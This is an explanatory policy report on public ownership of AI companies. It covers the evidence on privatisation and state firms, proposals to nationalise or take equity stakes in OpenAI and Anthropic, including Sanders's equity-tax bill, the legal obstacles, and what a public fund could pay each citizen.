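| 17 companies that the US government partly owned after the Second World War | No significant difference from private companies |

The airline result implies that, after ten years, a privatized airline would be 17% to 22% more productive than if the state had kept it.

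These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of ownership, because governments tend to own companies in industries where markets work badly, and they often sell their healthiest companies first. The 17 American companies are least affected by this problem, because the government seized its stakes as "enemy" property in wartime rather than choosing them for business reasons. They did about as well as private companies, though a study could easily miss a moderate difference in a sample of 17.

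Some state companies also improved while the state still owned them. In January 1990 the Polish government freed prices, let in competitors and pledged not to bail companies out, and its state companies performed significantly better over the next three years. Canadian National, a state railway, caught up with its private rival between 1992 and 1995, when its sale was expected but had not happened. Both cases fit Kornai's explanation, since the companies improved once their managers stopped expecting a rescue. But this discipline can be hard to keep up. Indian state companies became more efficient during official "efficiency drives" and slipped back afterwards.

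A more efficient company does not always leave the public better off. After Britain broke up and sold its state electricity generator in 1990, annual costs were permanently about 5% lower than economists expected under state ownership. But producers and their shareholders gained more than the total savings, so consumers and the government were worse off. When Mexico privatized state companies, an estimated 64% of the rise in profitability came from better incentives, but 31% was money that had gone to workers who lost their jobs.

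In later research, the effect of privatisation varies more by country. Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006), in *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, tracked nearly every manufacturer that was originally state-owned in four countries, and adjusted for how well each was doing before its sale. Privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by 3% in Russia. Hsieh and Song (2015) studied China, where the government closed or sold many small state companies from the late 1990s and reorganised the large ones as corporations. The remaining state companies almost caught up with private companies in output per worker, but still produced much less for the capital they used. Polterovich (2012), in *Privatization and the Rational Ownership Structure*, reviews evidence from many countries and concludes that the advantage of private owners depends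 on a country's stage of development and the quality of its institutions.

Norway and Singapore have the best-known successes of state ownership. The Norwegian state founded the oil company Statoil, now Equinor, in 1972, sold part of it on the stock market in 2001 and still owns 67%. Equinor became a leader in offshore drilling and has paid the state large dividends, although it lost about $20 billion on its American business. Singapore's government moved its shares in 35 companies into a holding company, Temasek, in 1974. Temasek still owns most of Singapore Airlines and more than a quarter of DBS, the largest bank in South-East Asia. Ang and Ding (2006) found that investors valued Singapore's government-linked companies more highly than comparable private ones, after allowing for size and profitability.

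Both governments leave daily decisions to professional managers, and their companies have private co-owners and foreign competitors. These arrangements do not guarantee success. Brazil's Petrobras, another listed oil company under state control, wrote off about $2 billion in 2015 for bribes and inflated contracts. Norway and Singapore also have unusually honest civil services, which other governments cannot create by adopting the legal structure of a company like Temasek.

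### State money in AI so far

China has the longest record of state investment in AI companies. Its national and local governments run venture capital funds that buy stakes in young companies, often with the decision rights mentioned earlier. Of the Chinese AI companies that received both government and private venture capital, 71% got the government's money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. Private investors may have seen the government's investment as a sign of approval. But the figure excludes companies that got government money and never attracted private investors, so it doesn't show how often officials chose well.

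*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja et al., 2024) provides better evidence. It found that government funds backed companies with weaker records than those private funds backed, and that the government-backed companies then grew faster. This is some reason to doubt that officials always pick badly, at least when they buy small stakes in many start-ups, but we can infer little from it about how they would run one enormous laboratory.

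Britain's sovereign AI fund resembles the Chinese funds but is much smaller. The government wants it to reduce the country's dependence on foreign AI. It has £500 million (about $675 million), less than 1% of the $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from its November share sales. The fund could buy useful stakes in several small companies, but Britain would still buy its most capable models from abroad.

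Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released an AI model called Apertus in September 2025. Its larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and was trained on about 15 trillion fragments of text in more than 1,000 languages. The developers published the finished model, the training data and the method, and excluded websites whose owners had opted out of AI training. Apertus was well behind the best commercial models when it came out. It is free to download, so there are no profits to share, and the public benefits by using it.

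### Nationalising a company that investors reject

*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) calls for US state ownership on a far larger scale than Apertus, but only if private ownership fails. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist (not the senator), argue that a leading model costs a great deal to train and becomes outdated within months, while rivals sell similar products and open-source and Chinese developers give away models that are only slightly worse. The laboratories may therefore never make a lasting profit, even though many people would miss them if they closed.

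As in Cournot's model, competition can leave companies unable to recover their training costs even though their customers gain a great deal.

Schneier and Sanders would divide each failed company in two. A public body like the national laboratories would develop the models under congressional oversight, and local or regional utilities would run the data centres at regulated prices. They expect the models to carry no advertising and to be trained only on properly licensed data. They would not pay off executives or investors, and would bring researchers' pay into line with civil service pay.

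Investors have not rejected either company so far, although OpenAI has had to lower its target valuation. The proposal is a plan for a crash, and its advantage is that a bankrupt company would be cheap to buy. It also avoids part of Kornai's problem, since investors who expect to lose everything in a crash have no reason to take risks in the hope of a rescue.

Suppliers might still hope for a government bailout. A government that took over Anthropic and honoured its $231 billion of contracts with Google and Amazon would be rescuing two of the richest companies in the world. It would do better to let Anthropic go through bankruptcy first, because a bankruptcy court can release a company from such commitments.

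The pay proposal is the weakest part. If Google or xAI survived the crash, they could hire the best researchers away from a laboratory on civil service salaries, and by Schneier and Sanders's own account the models left behind would be out of date within months. Having an outside contractor run the laboratory might avoid this. The US Department of Energy already owns 17 national laboratories and has contractors run all but one, so most of their scientists are not on federal pay scales.

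The public would also have to cover the losses. OpenAI's reported loss of $38.5 billion in 2025 equals about 19% of the $200 billion Congress spends on research and development each year. A public laboratory could train fewer models and stop duplicating its rivals' work, as Schneier and Sanders suggest, but it would fall behind any private or Chinese competitor that kept spending. That may be acceptable if the government wants cheap, reliable AI for ordinary uses, but not if it wants to control the most dangerous systems, because others would be building them.

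R Street opposes state ownership in any form. Its paper *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* argues that nobody knows in advance which technical approach will work, so a country needs many companies trying different ones. It says that once officials own part of the industry, they have to choose among approaches, and companies put their effort into pleasing officials. R Street would use broad taxes and generally applicable regulation instead.

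The argument about experiments is a good reason not to merge the leading laboratories into one, but a much weaker reason to oppose a public laboratory alongside private ones, since that would add an experiment. R Street's historical cases are also mixed. R Street blames Germany's slow broadband on the state's remaining stake in Deutsche Telekom and contrasts Germany with Scandinavia, where broadband spread faster. But the Norwegian state owned more than half of Telenor, and the Swedish state owned a large part of Telia, so state shareholding alone cannot explain the difference.

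R Street concedes that Airbus, which European governments set up in the 1970s, became a real competitor to Boeing, but it objects to the interference that came with the governments' money. When the A380 airliner fell more than two years behind schedule in 2006, the French president and the German chancellor negotiated over which country's workers would lose their jobs. A state-owned AI company with data centres in several states could expect similar interference from senators.

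### Whether the profit reaches households

State ownership sends profits to the treasury, which is not obliged to pass them on to citizens. Legislators can spend the money on pensions, schools, weapons or interest on the debt. Sandler notes that the American government's recent stakes in companies give taxpayers no clear route to any dividends or capital gains. A citizen may in some sense own part of Intel, but she cannot sell her share and receives no payment from it.

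Norway shows that a well-run state can share oil wealth with its citizens without paying households directly. It puts its oil revenue into a sovereign wealth fund and spends a small part of the fund each year through the ordinary budget, so Norwegians benefit through public services and lower taxes. Most of that revenue comes from a 78% tax on oil profits and from the state's direct shares in oil fields, neither of which depends on owning the oil company Equinor. Equinor's dividends are a small part of the revenue.

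A state AI company may have no profit to pass on to the public. In 1982, Mexican state companies received subsidies and other transfers equal to 12.7% of national income, so the public was paying to support them. A state AI company could also choose to give up profit by charging low prices, as Schneier and Sanders's regulated utilities would. The gain would then go mainly to businesses and other heavy users, as it does when private companies compete.

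State ownership alone gives the government a company's profit but doesn't determine who eventually benefits from it. A law could require the company to divide a fixed share of its profit among all citizens. Legislators could repeal the law, but people who receive a regular payment tend to vote to keep it, so the law would be safer than a promise to spend the money well.

### Police powers and advanced AI in the same hands

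A government that owned the leading AI companies would combine their technology with its power to arrest, tax and wage war. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* warns that AI may become "aligned with political power". The Washington Examiner's *The government has no business in AI* gives the example of a government model that might weight newspapers differently depending on who was president.

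Surveillance is a more serious case. Suppose a ministry wants the names of everyone who has asked a chatbot about organising a strike. A private company can demand a warrant and fight the request in court. If the government owns the company, the people who would have resisted the request work for the government. Rulers have also always needed many clerks, police and soldiers, some of whom refuse orders or leak them. AI that could do the clerks' work would remove part of that check, and its owner could have it trained to obey.

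Private ownership offers less protection than this suggests, because a government can pressure companies it does not own. R Street itself complains that the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission has threatened private broadcasters' licences over their news coverage. Private owners can also misuse AI, and while they have no power to arrest people, voters cannot remove them.

The size of the danger depends on what the state owns and who inside the state controls it. If one ministry ran every leading laboratory, people who distrusted it would have no alternative. If Congress took over OpenAI and Anthropic after a crash, people could still turn to Google. An independent board whose members served fixed terms could also make it harder for a president to give the laboratories secret orders. A published model like Apertus carries the least risk of this kind, because anyone who has downloaded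 a copy can keep using it after a minister orders a change. For the same reason, the government could not take a copy back from someone who used it to do harm.

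## How the public could acquire part of an AI company

A government that wants only part of an AI company could collect shares as a tax, accept them as a gift, take them in exchange for a subsidy or buy them on the market. The most detailed proposal is an equity tax, which a company pays in its own shares instead of cash. In *Sharing the Algorithm* (2025), Bearer-Friend and Polcz propose that companies that own generative AI pay this tax once.

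### A tax paid in shares

Bearer-Friend and Polcz, two American law professors, propose the tax to address four harms. Developers trained their models on copyrighted work without permission, their products may put people out of work, AI systems can reproduce racial and other bias, and the profits go to a small group of shareholders. A public stake would pay something to everyone. If the shares carried votes, the public's representatives could also press the companies to reduce bias.

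The tax addresses some of these harms better than others. Windfall Trust's *Brief #12*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, objects that a fund for all citizens would not direct money specifically to artists, displaced workers or victims of discrimination. A novelist whose books trained Claude would get the same payment as a neighbour who had never written anything. Bearer-Friend and Polcz accept that regulation and lawsuits would still be needed. Their tax is best suited to reducing the concentration of wealth, because it moves wealth directly from shareholders to the public.

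They also argue that lawsuits cannot compensate everyone whose work the companies used. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about roughly 500,000 pirated books, or about $3,000 a book. From this they suggest similar claims by website owners could reach hundreds of billions of dollars, or even over a trillion. That is probably far too high, since the settlement concerned pirated copies and most websites are open for anyone to read. But a court has accepted shares as compensation at least once. In 2025 a judge approved a settlement that gave a 23% stake in the facial-recognition company Clearview AI to people whose photographs it had collected.

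Collecting shares has practical advantages over collecting cash. A company that is losing money, as OpenAI is, owes no income tax, but it can still issue shares. New shares also reduce the percentage held by foreign investors, who are otherwise hard for the United States to tax.

Congress would have to decide what kind of shares to ask for. The simplest design is to ask for every class of share the company already has, in the same proportions. The public would then hold the same shares as private investors, who would object if the company stopped paying dividends on them. But the public would also own part of the company's other businesses, and would have more votes in some companies than in others.

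Alternatively, a company could move its AI business into a subsidiary and give the public part of it. The public's stake would then cover only AI, but the parent could shift profits out of the subsidiary. Google, for example, could charge its AI subsidiary a high price for computing power, and there would be no other outside shareholders to object. A third design is a new kind of share with terms written by Congress, such as a right to profits or a seat on the board.

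Bearer-Friend and Polcz leave the rate to politicians, but they would levy the tax only once because they do not want the government to gain control. An annual tax of 5% of the shares would give the government more than half of a company after 14 years.

### The Senate bill

Sanders cited their article when he announced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the Senate on 18 June 2026 as S. 4825. The bill copies the companies' existing share classes but sets the rate at 50%.

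A company would owe the tax if it took in more than $200 million a year from AI. The bill counts money from AI data centres, the chips and computers inside them, advanced robotics, and models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetical operations. That covers Nvidia and the owners of large data centres as well as OpenAI and Anthropic, and it may cover a manufacturer of self-driving tractors. Taxing more than the laboratories makes sense because, as Windfall Trust points out, AI's profits may end up with the laboratories' suppliers, and a fund that held only laboratories would miss those profits. The bill does nothing about profits that go to businesses that use AI.

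The company must pay in newly issued shares, regardless of what its charter says about issuing them. Suppose it has 100 shares and is worth $1,000, so each share is worth $10. To give the government half, it issues 100 more. The company is still worth $1,000 but now has 200 shares, so each is worth $5. Someone who owned ten shares still has ten, but their stake falls from 10% of the company to 5%, and its value falls from $100 to $50.

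This dilution is more costly to shareholders than the kind that happens in a funding round. In a funding round, the buyers' money keeps up the value of existing stakes. Under the bill, no money comes in. If a public body is to hold a fraction *s* of a company that has *n* shares, the company has to issue

*n* × *s* / (1 − *s*)

new ones, and every existing holder loses the fraction *s* of their wealth in the company. At Anthropic's listing value, Amazon's 14.6% would shrink to 7.3%, and its worth would fall from about $219 billion to $110 billion. Employees, pension funds and children with SpaceX shares in their Trump Accounts would lose in the same proportion.

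A company that underpaid would owe 60% instead of 50%, so it would have to issue 150 new shares for every 100 existing ones. Failing to file a return would add a $1 million penalty, which is tiny compared with the tax. Businesses that bought more than $25 million of AI products a year would have to name their suppliers, to help the tax authority find companies that hadn't filed, according to Sanders's summary of the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*.

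The bill would require a company with other businesses to split off its AI business within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI business. Google would have to separate its AI business from its advertising business, and xAI would have to separate from SpaceX's rocket business. The separated company could not share directors with a non-AI company, lend to one or enter joint ventures with one. These rules are strict, but they address the weakness of the subsidiary design, because the AI company would have no parent to divert its profits.

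They may also go further than Sanders intended. The bill says a company engaged in any other business may not "hold" an AI company, but it does not define "hold". Read broadly, the rule would force Amazon to sell its Anthropic stake and bar most pension managers from holding AI companies. The deadline is also unrealistic. AT&T, the American telephone monopoly, took about two years to carry out the break-up it agreed to in 1982.

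**Moving abroad.** A company sometimes escapes American tax through an inversion, in which a foreign company takes it over on paper. The bill would treat the foreign buyer as American if the AI company's former shareholders held more than half of it afterwards, or if the buyer's managers were mainly in the United States and the group had at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income there. A buyer with substantial business in its own country would be exempt.

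**Status.** The bill is very unlikely to pass. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation tracker, listed Sanders as the only sponsor. In mid-August, it showed no action on the bill since the day he introduced it, when the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Roll Call (2026) judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans controlled Congress. Unless it passes before this Congress ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to introduce it again.

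### Gifts from the companies

OpenAI has proposed something much smaller. Its April paper called for a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, including people with no investments. In July, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Altman had suggested each leading AI company give the government 5% of its equity. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a proposed donation of 1% to 5% from OpenAI itself, using no taxpayers' money, after more than a year of talks with the White House.

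Those accounts differ on which companies would give up shares, and the difference matters to OpenAI's shareholders. At the $852 billion valuation from its last completed funding round, 5% of OpenAI is worth about $43 billion. If only OpenAI gave, its shareholders would bear that cost while Anthropic's kept their full stakes. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns roughly 23% of OpenAI, would lose almost $10 billion.

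A company might still have reasons to give the public a stake. Zuckerman suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own difficulty in making a profit. A gift of 5% also looks cheap compared with a tax of 50%. OpenAI's directors would have to show that giving away $43 billion served the company or its public purpose, and an investor could sue if they did not.

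Trump has been enthusiastic but vague. On 5 June he promised a White House meeting with the companies, perhaps the following week, TRT World reported. Five days later, *Trump Reveals Controversial Plan to Make Americans ‘Very Rich’* (Mitchell, 2026) cited reports that the executives had not yet been invited. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July. Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June, but it provides for companies to submit advanced models for a voluntary 30-day review (Fortune, 2026) and does not require them to hand over shares.

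The talks had not led to an announced agreement by 7 October, when Cameron (2026) described the AI wealth fund in *Silicon Valley Socialism* as an idea that was "circulating". The 5% is therefore a reported suggestion that no company has publicly committed to.

### Shares in exchange for a subsidy

The government's deal with Intel in August 2025 is a completed precedent, which gave it just under 10% of the company. Intel was due to receive $5.7 billion in grants from money Congress had set aside to help companies build chip factories in the United States, plus $3.2 billion for making secure chips for the military. The Trump administration paid the $8.9 billion but took 433.3 million new Intel shares in return.

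Taxpayers got shares in Intel without spending more than Congress had already promised. Intel's shareholders gave up about a tenth of the company for money they had expected Intel to receive as a grant. The government paid $20.47 a share when the market price was $24.80, so the shares were worth about $1.9 billion more than it paid. The government also dropped its right to a share of the profits on an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

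The government would find it hard to make the same exchange with an AI laboratory, because it has little to offer that a laboratory needs on that scale. The $8.9 billion that bought a tenth of Intel would buy about 0.6% of Anthropic. Federal land, electricity or loan guarantees might be worth more to a laboratory than cash. But a president who demanded shares in exchange for a permit would be selling a decision that officials are legally supposed to make on its merits.

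### Buying shares on the market

Anyone can now buy Anthropic's Class A shares, and a public fund could do so without a new tax or the company's consent. A 5% stake would cost $75 billion at the listing price. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $3 billion a year in interest. The stake would be about four-fifths as much stock as Anthropic sold in its public offering, so the fund would probably push up the price as it bought. The fund could not buy OpenAI shares on an exchange until OpenAI lists.

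Dean Baker, an economist writing for the think tank CEPR, believes AI shares are in a bubble and warns that buying them with public money would raise their prices further and let AI billionaires cash out. Even without a bubble, shareholders who sell at the market price lose nothing, and the public gains only if the shares later return more than the interest on its debt. Buying shares is therefore a poor way to move wealth from their current owners to the public, though it may be a useful investment.

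The public also takes on more risk. If Anthropic's price halved, a fund that had bought its stake would lose $37.5 billion of borrowed money. Sanders's office claims in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that under his bill the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares, but the fund would still lose value, leaving less money for payments to citizens.

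### Shares in place of corporate tax

Baker's own proposal would have every corporation give the government a non-voting stake equal to the corporate tax rate, now 21%, instead of paying the tax. The government would receive the same dividends and buyback terms as other shareholders. Baker aims to end tax avoidance, since a company that hid profit from the government would also have to hide it from its own investors.

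For a company that already pays its full tax, the change makes little difference in the long run. Suppose a company earns $10 billion and pays $4 billion of it in dividends. The present 21% tax takes $2.1 billion. With 21% of the shares, the government would receive $840 million in dividends, and its stake in the $6 billion the company keeps would be worth $1.26 billion. The total is also $2.1 billion, but the government would have to wait for most of it. Private shareholders keep 79% of the profit either way, so the extra cost falls mainly on the owners of companies that avoid tax today.

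A loss-making AI company pays no corporate tax now, so its shareholders would lose more at first. At a valuation of $852 billion, a 21% stake in OpenAI would be worth about $179 billion. Its investors would lose less than that, because they already expect OpenAI to pay tax one day, and the shares they kept would be worth more without that tax.

Baker is too optimistic in seeing "no obvious downside". A shareholder that is also a supplier, as Google is to Anthropic, could still take money out of the company through the prices in its contracts instead of through dividends. The government would need to police such contracts much as it polices tax shelters. It would also need a rule for later funding rounds, which would dilute its 21% stake.

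| Route | New shares from a company that has 100 | Who bears the cost at first |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders's bill, 50% | 100 | Existing shareholders |
| Reported gift, 5% | 5.3 | Shareholders of the companies that give |
| Intel's exchange, just under 10% | About 11 | Taxpayers supply the subsidy; shareholders give up stock for it |
| Purchase on the exchange | None | Taxpayers |
| Baker's proposal, 21% | 26.6 | Mainly shareholders of companies that avoid tax |

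### Whether the Constitution allows it

Under the US Constitution, the government has to compensate owners for property it takes, but not for taxes it collects. Shareholders would argue that a levy of half their company is a taking. If a court agreed, the government would owe them the market value of the shares. Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion, so the government would have to pay that much to shareholders, and the public would be no richer.

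According to Bearer-Friend and Polcz, the biggest obstacle is fungibility, meaning that one unit of something is as good as any other. Courts tend to treat a demand for money as a tax and a demand for a particular piece of property as a taking. Listed shares are close to money because anyone can sell them at a known price, although no court has ruled on the point. OpenAI's shares are harder to treat like money while they have no public market. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that issuing new shares confiscates nobody's existing ones. That is formally correct, but a judge may care more that each existing share has lost half its value.

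Courts also ask whether a levy falls on a broad group and pays for general purposes. Sanders's bill defines its targets by activity and size rather than by name, and would spend the money on the whole population. Both features help in defending it as a tax. Baker's version would be easier to defend because it would apply to every corporation.

In *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax from oyster packers in oyster shells. But that case concerned a state, not Congress, and oyster shells are very different from half of a trillion-dollar company. In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), the court held that a government may seize property to cover a tax debt but may not keep more than the debt. Sanders's tax is half of the shares, so there is no separate debt in dollars. Congress could lower the legal risk by setting the tax in dollars and accepting shares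 as payment, but it would then have to value unlisted companies.

Shareholders could also argue that the levy is a "direct" tax, which the Constitution requires Congress to divide among the states by population. The tax would then be unworkable, because California has about 12% of the population and its companies could bear only about 12% of the total, even though most of the leading laboratories are there. Sanders's bill tries to avoid the rule by calling the levy an excise, which is a tax on an activity, such as selling petrol. But the courts would not have to accept that label, and Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that the levy's economic effect is closer to that of a property tax. They suggest that a state such as California could avoid this particular rule by levying its own equity tax.

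Sanders's bill calls AI a "public resource" because it learned from humanity's books, art and conversations, and cites Alaska's oil fund as a model. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute objects to the comparison because Alaska and Norway built their funds from resources their governments already owned or controlled. DeHaven is right about the law. A government can set terms before it lets anyone drill for oil, but it never owned the novels and photographs used to train ChatGPT. People may still deserve a share because their work was useful, but that is a moral argument for a tax and does not show that the state already has a claim.

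Gifts of shares do not raise the takings problem, because the companies would agree to them, but the government needs legal authority to keep them. Trump ordered officials in February 2025 to plan a sovereign wealth fund, but DeHaven points out that no formal fund exists and that an executive order cannot create one. An existing law lets the Treasury accept gifts of property such as shares, but it must sell them and use the money to reduce the national debt. To hold OpenAI's shares and pay the dividends to citizens, the government would almost certainly need a new law. Congress has passed such laws before, including one that explicitly allows the US International Development Finance Corporation, which invests abroad, to own shares in private companies.

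### Whether investors would stay away

Bearer-Friend and Polcz admit that an equity tax would make AI a less attractive investment and would probably slow its development somewhat. They expect the effect to be tolerable because AI has been so lucrative for shareholders and the tax takes no cash out of the companies. They also argue that the tax system already subsidises AI, so taxing it more would partly offset that subsidy. Critics quoted by The Center Square predict that Sanders's bill would put American companies at a disadvantage and drive them abroad.

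The damage a tax would do depends on its rate and on how it treats new investment. Suppose an investor puts $1 million into a start-up that has a 10% chance of making the stake worth $20 million and will otherwise fail. On average the stake is worth $2 million. If the government takes half of every company that succeeds, the average falls to $1 million, which only equals the amount invested, so there is no financial reason to invest. A 5% levy would reduce the average stake only to $1.9 million.

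The $200 million threshold makes this worse for companies just below it. If a company worth $10 billion had AI revenue of $190 million, another $20 million of sales would cost its owners $5 billion, so they would be better off turning the customers away. Bearer-Friend and Polcz mention the option of graduated rates, which would remove the sudden jump.

A less visible provision of the bill may do more harm than the initial tax. Whenever the company later issued shares to investors or staff, it would have to give the fund an equal number for free, even though Sanders calls the tax one-time. Suppose a company worth $200 billion has already paid the tax, so private shareholders and the fund each own $100 billion of it. The company then raises $20 billion from new investors to build a data centre worth $20 billion. It is now worth $220 billion, and private shareholders still own half, or $110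 billion. The new investors need $20 billion of that to match what they put in, which leaves the earlier private shareholders with $90 billion. They have lost $10 billion even though the data centre is worth what it cost.

Those shareholders would break even only if the data centre were worth $40 billion. Private investors would supply all the new money and receive half of what it produced, so if the company had to sell shares to pay for a project, it should reject any project worth less than twice its cost. It could avoid this problem by borrowing instead, but a company with more debt is more likely to go bankrupt when AI revenue disappoints.

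The provision exists because the fund's half would otherwise shrink with every funding round. Congress could instead let the half shrink, as an ordinary shareholder's percentage does, or have the fund pay the market price for enough new shares to keep its half. With either change, a company would lose nothing by selling shares to finance a project that was worth its cost.

Existing companies would find it difficult to move abroad, since the bill would still treat most of them as American if their managers and much of their business stayed in the United States. A founder could start a new company in London or Toronto, and the anti-inversion rules would not cover it because they apply only to foreign companies that take over American ones. The tax is not expressly limited to American companies, but the US government would find it hard to make a British company issue half its shares to the Treasury.

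Windfall Trust warns that investors may leave because a government that has taken shares once may do so again. If they see a 20% chance of a second 50% levy, they should pay about 10% less for the shares today. An equity tax can take half of a company's value in a day, and no Congress can stop a later one from repeating it. People still invest knowing that Congress can raise other taxes, but a corporate tax increase takes only part of each year's profit.

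## What a public stake would pay each person

Taking half of an AI company's shares would cost its owners a fortune, but each citizen's part of the proceeds depends on how many citizens there are. If a fund is worth *V*, pays out a fraction *r* of its value each year and divides the money equally among *N* people, each of them receives

*V* × *r* / *N*.

The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders estimates that his fund would be worth $7 trillion and that a 5% payout could give everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. It does not give a population figure, but a $350 billion payout split among 342 million people, roughly the present US population, comes to $1,023 each, or $85 a month.

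| What the fund holds | Value | Yearly payment at 5% | After share prices halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of every company Sanders would tax | $7 trillion | $1,023 | $512 |
| Half of OpenAI and Anthropic | $1.18 trillion | $172 | $86 |
| 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic | $118 billion | $17 | $9 |
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $6 | $3 |

These figures value OpenAI at $852 billion and Anthropic at its listing price. The two companies would supply only about a sixth of Sanders's $7 trillion. The rest would have to come from chipmakers, data centre owners and the AI businesses that companies such as Google would be required to split off. Nobody knows what those AI businesses would be worth on their own.

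OpenAI's value is also uncertain. Dina (2026) reports in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* that investors made offers in September at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. At those valuations, a 5% stake would pay each person $9 to $11 a year.

Sanders's $1,023 is also a maximum. His bill only authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's value, less running costs, so Congress would have to vote for the money. Congress could spend some of the money on health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. If half went to services, each person would get $512 in cash even if share prices did not fall.

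A fall in share prices would quickly reduce payments to households, because the bill bases each year's 5% on the average of the fund's month-end values that year. If prices halved midway through the year and stayed there, the payment would be about a quarter lower that year and half its original size the next. A brief dip would reduce it much less. AI shares fell sharply in June and July 2026, for example, but many have since rebounded, the German broadcaster DW reports.

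### Where the cash would come from

In *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, Avi-Yonah, a tax law professor at the University of Michigan, doubts that a public stake would produce much cash, since AI companies do not typically pay dividends. The government would have to sell shares to raise revenue, and each sale would reduce its stake.

The newest companies support his point. Anthropic ruled out near-term dividends in its stock market filing, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's IPO filing confirms no dividends for investors* (2026). SpaceX expects to pay none in the foreseeable future, Business Today (2026) reports. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). OpenAI's losses were widening in August, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

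Anthropic is in better shape. It had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026, but Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If it had ignored those commitments and paid all $3.9 billion to shareholders, a public fund that owned half the company would have received $5.70 per American.

Some older companies that Sanders would tax, including Nvidia, do pay dividends, but large American companies as a group pay only about 1% of their market value in dividends each year. At that rate, a $7 trillion fund would collect $70 billion a year, or $205 a person, and the other $818 would have to come from another source.

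Suppose the fund gets no dividends and sells 5% of its remaining shares every year. If it starts with half of a company and nothing replaces what it sells, then after *t* years it owns

50% × 0.95^*t*.

As the fund sells shares each year, its stake falls to 25% after about 13.5 years and to 11% after 30. Avi-Yonah concludes that there may ultimately be no revenue left. This is too pessimistic if the companies keep growing. If share prices rise by 5.3% a year, the growth offsets the sales and the payment stays at $1,023, though inflation erodes its value. With 7% growth the payment rises by 1.7% a year, and with no growth it halves in 13.5 years. In all three cases the fund ends up owning less of the company and so has fewer votes.

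The fund might also struggle to sell so much stock at the market price. Sales of $350 billion a year would be nearly four times what Anthropic raised in its public offering. Investors would know that the fund had to sell, so they could wait for lower prices.

A government can still gain from shares it never sells. Intel's stock rose almost 400% between the government's purchase in August 2025 and July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). That would make the stake worth roughly $50 billion, or about $150 for every American, but households have no claim on it. In *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, the sovereign wealth fund researcher Schena (2026) says any AI fund must first answer several questions, including how the government would earn income.

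### What the Senate bill allows

Under the clause "Preservation of equity interests" in the U.S. Senate text of Sanders's bill, no distribution "shall require the sale" of the fund's shares. The clause does not plainly forbid the fund's managers from choosing to sell. But if they refused to sell, Congress could spend only the cash that the fund had already received. The fund could keep its shares and pay everyone $1,000 only if the companies paid dividends of 5%.

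The bill's requirement that companies match later share issues with free shares for the fund would partly replace what it sells. Suppose a company's new issues to investors and staff equal 2% of its existing stock each year, while the fund sells 5% of its holding. If the fund owns a fraction *p* of the company at the start of a year, it owns

(0.95*p* + 0.02) / 1.04

at the end. Repeating this year after year brings the fund's stake down to about 22%, where it stops falling. With new issues of 5% a year it would settle at 33%. The fund would therefore never run out of shares, but its stake would never return to 50% either, since it gets only half of each new batch.

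### Ways to avoid selling

Avi-Yonah considers whether the government could use a golden share to force companies to pay dividends, but finds this hard to reconcile with a plan that relies on ordinary shareholder rights. Companies would also have to pay out $700 billion for the public to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half of each company. Based on its listing value, Anthropic would have to pay $75 billion of that a year, nearly ten times the cash it was generating in early 2026. A forced dividend makes more sense for a company such as Nvidia, which earns more than it needs to spend on its business.

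He also mentions taking more shares as a tax every year, which he calls strange when a company has no profit. This would not solve the cash problem, because the fund would still have to sell the new shares.

Borrowing would let the fund keep its shares and votes. But if it borrowed $350 billion a year at 4% and let the interest build up, it would owe $4.2 trillion after ten years. If share prices had halved by then, the fund would hold $3.5 trillion of stock and be insolvent. Borrowing is reasonable for a year or two when prices are low, but it is a dangerous way to finance a permanent payment.

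Diversifying, by gradually selling AI shares and buying other assets, is the safest of these options for households. Norway's sovereign wealth fund holds shares in thousands of companies as well as bonds and property. Norges Bank Investment Management's *Stress testing* estimates what would happen to it in an "AI correction", in which heavy spending on AI fails to make the economy more productive. Its shares would lose 53% of their value, its bonds would gain 10%, and the whole fund would lose 35%. With the same losses, a payment of $1,023 would fall to $481 if the fund held only shares and to $665 if it held Norway's mix. A fund holding only AI companies would presumably lose more than either.

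A safer, diversified fund would hold a smaller stake in AI. It would have fewer votes in AI companies, and it would miss part of the gain if they did far better than the rest of the market. Sanders wants the fund to provide both income and control, but diversifying improves income and reduces control. His bill has no provision for buying other assets or for borrowing.

### Who bears the losses

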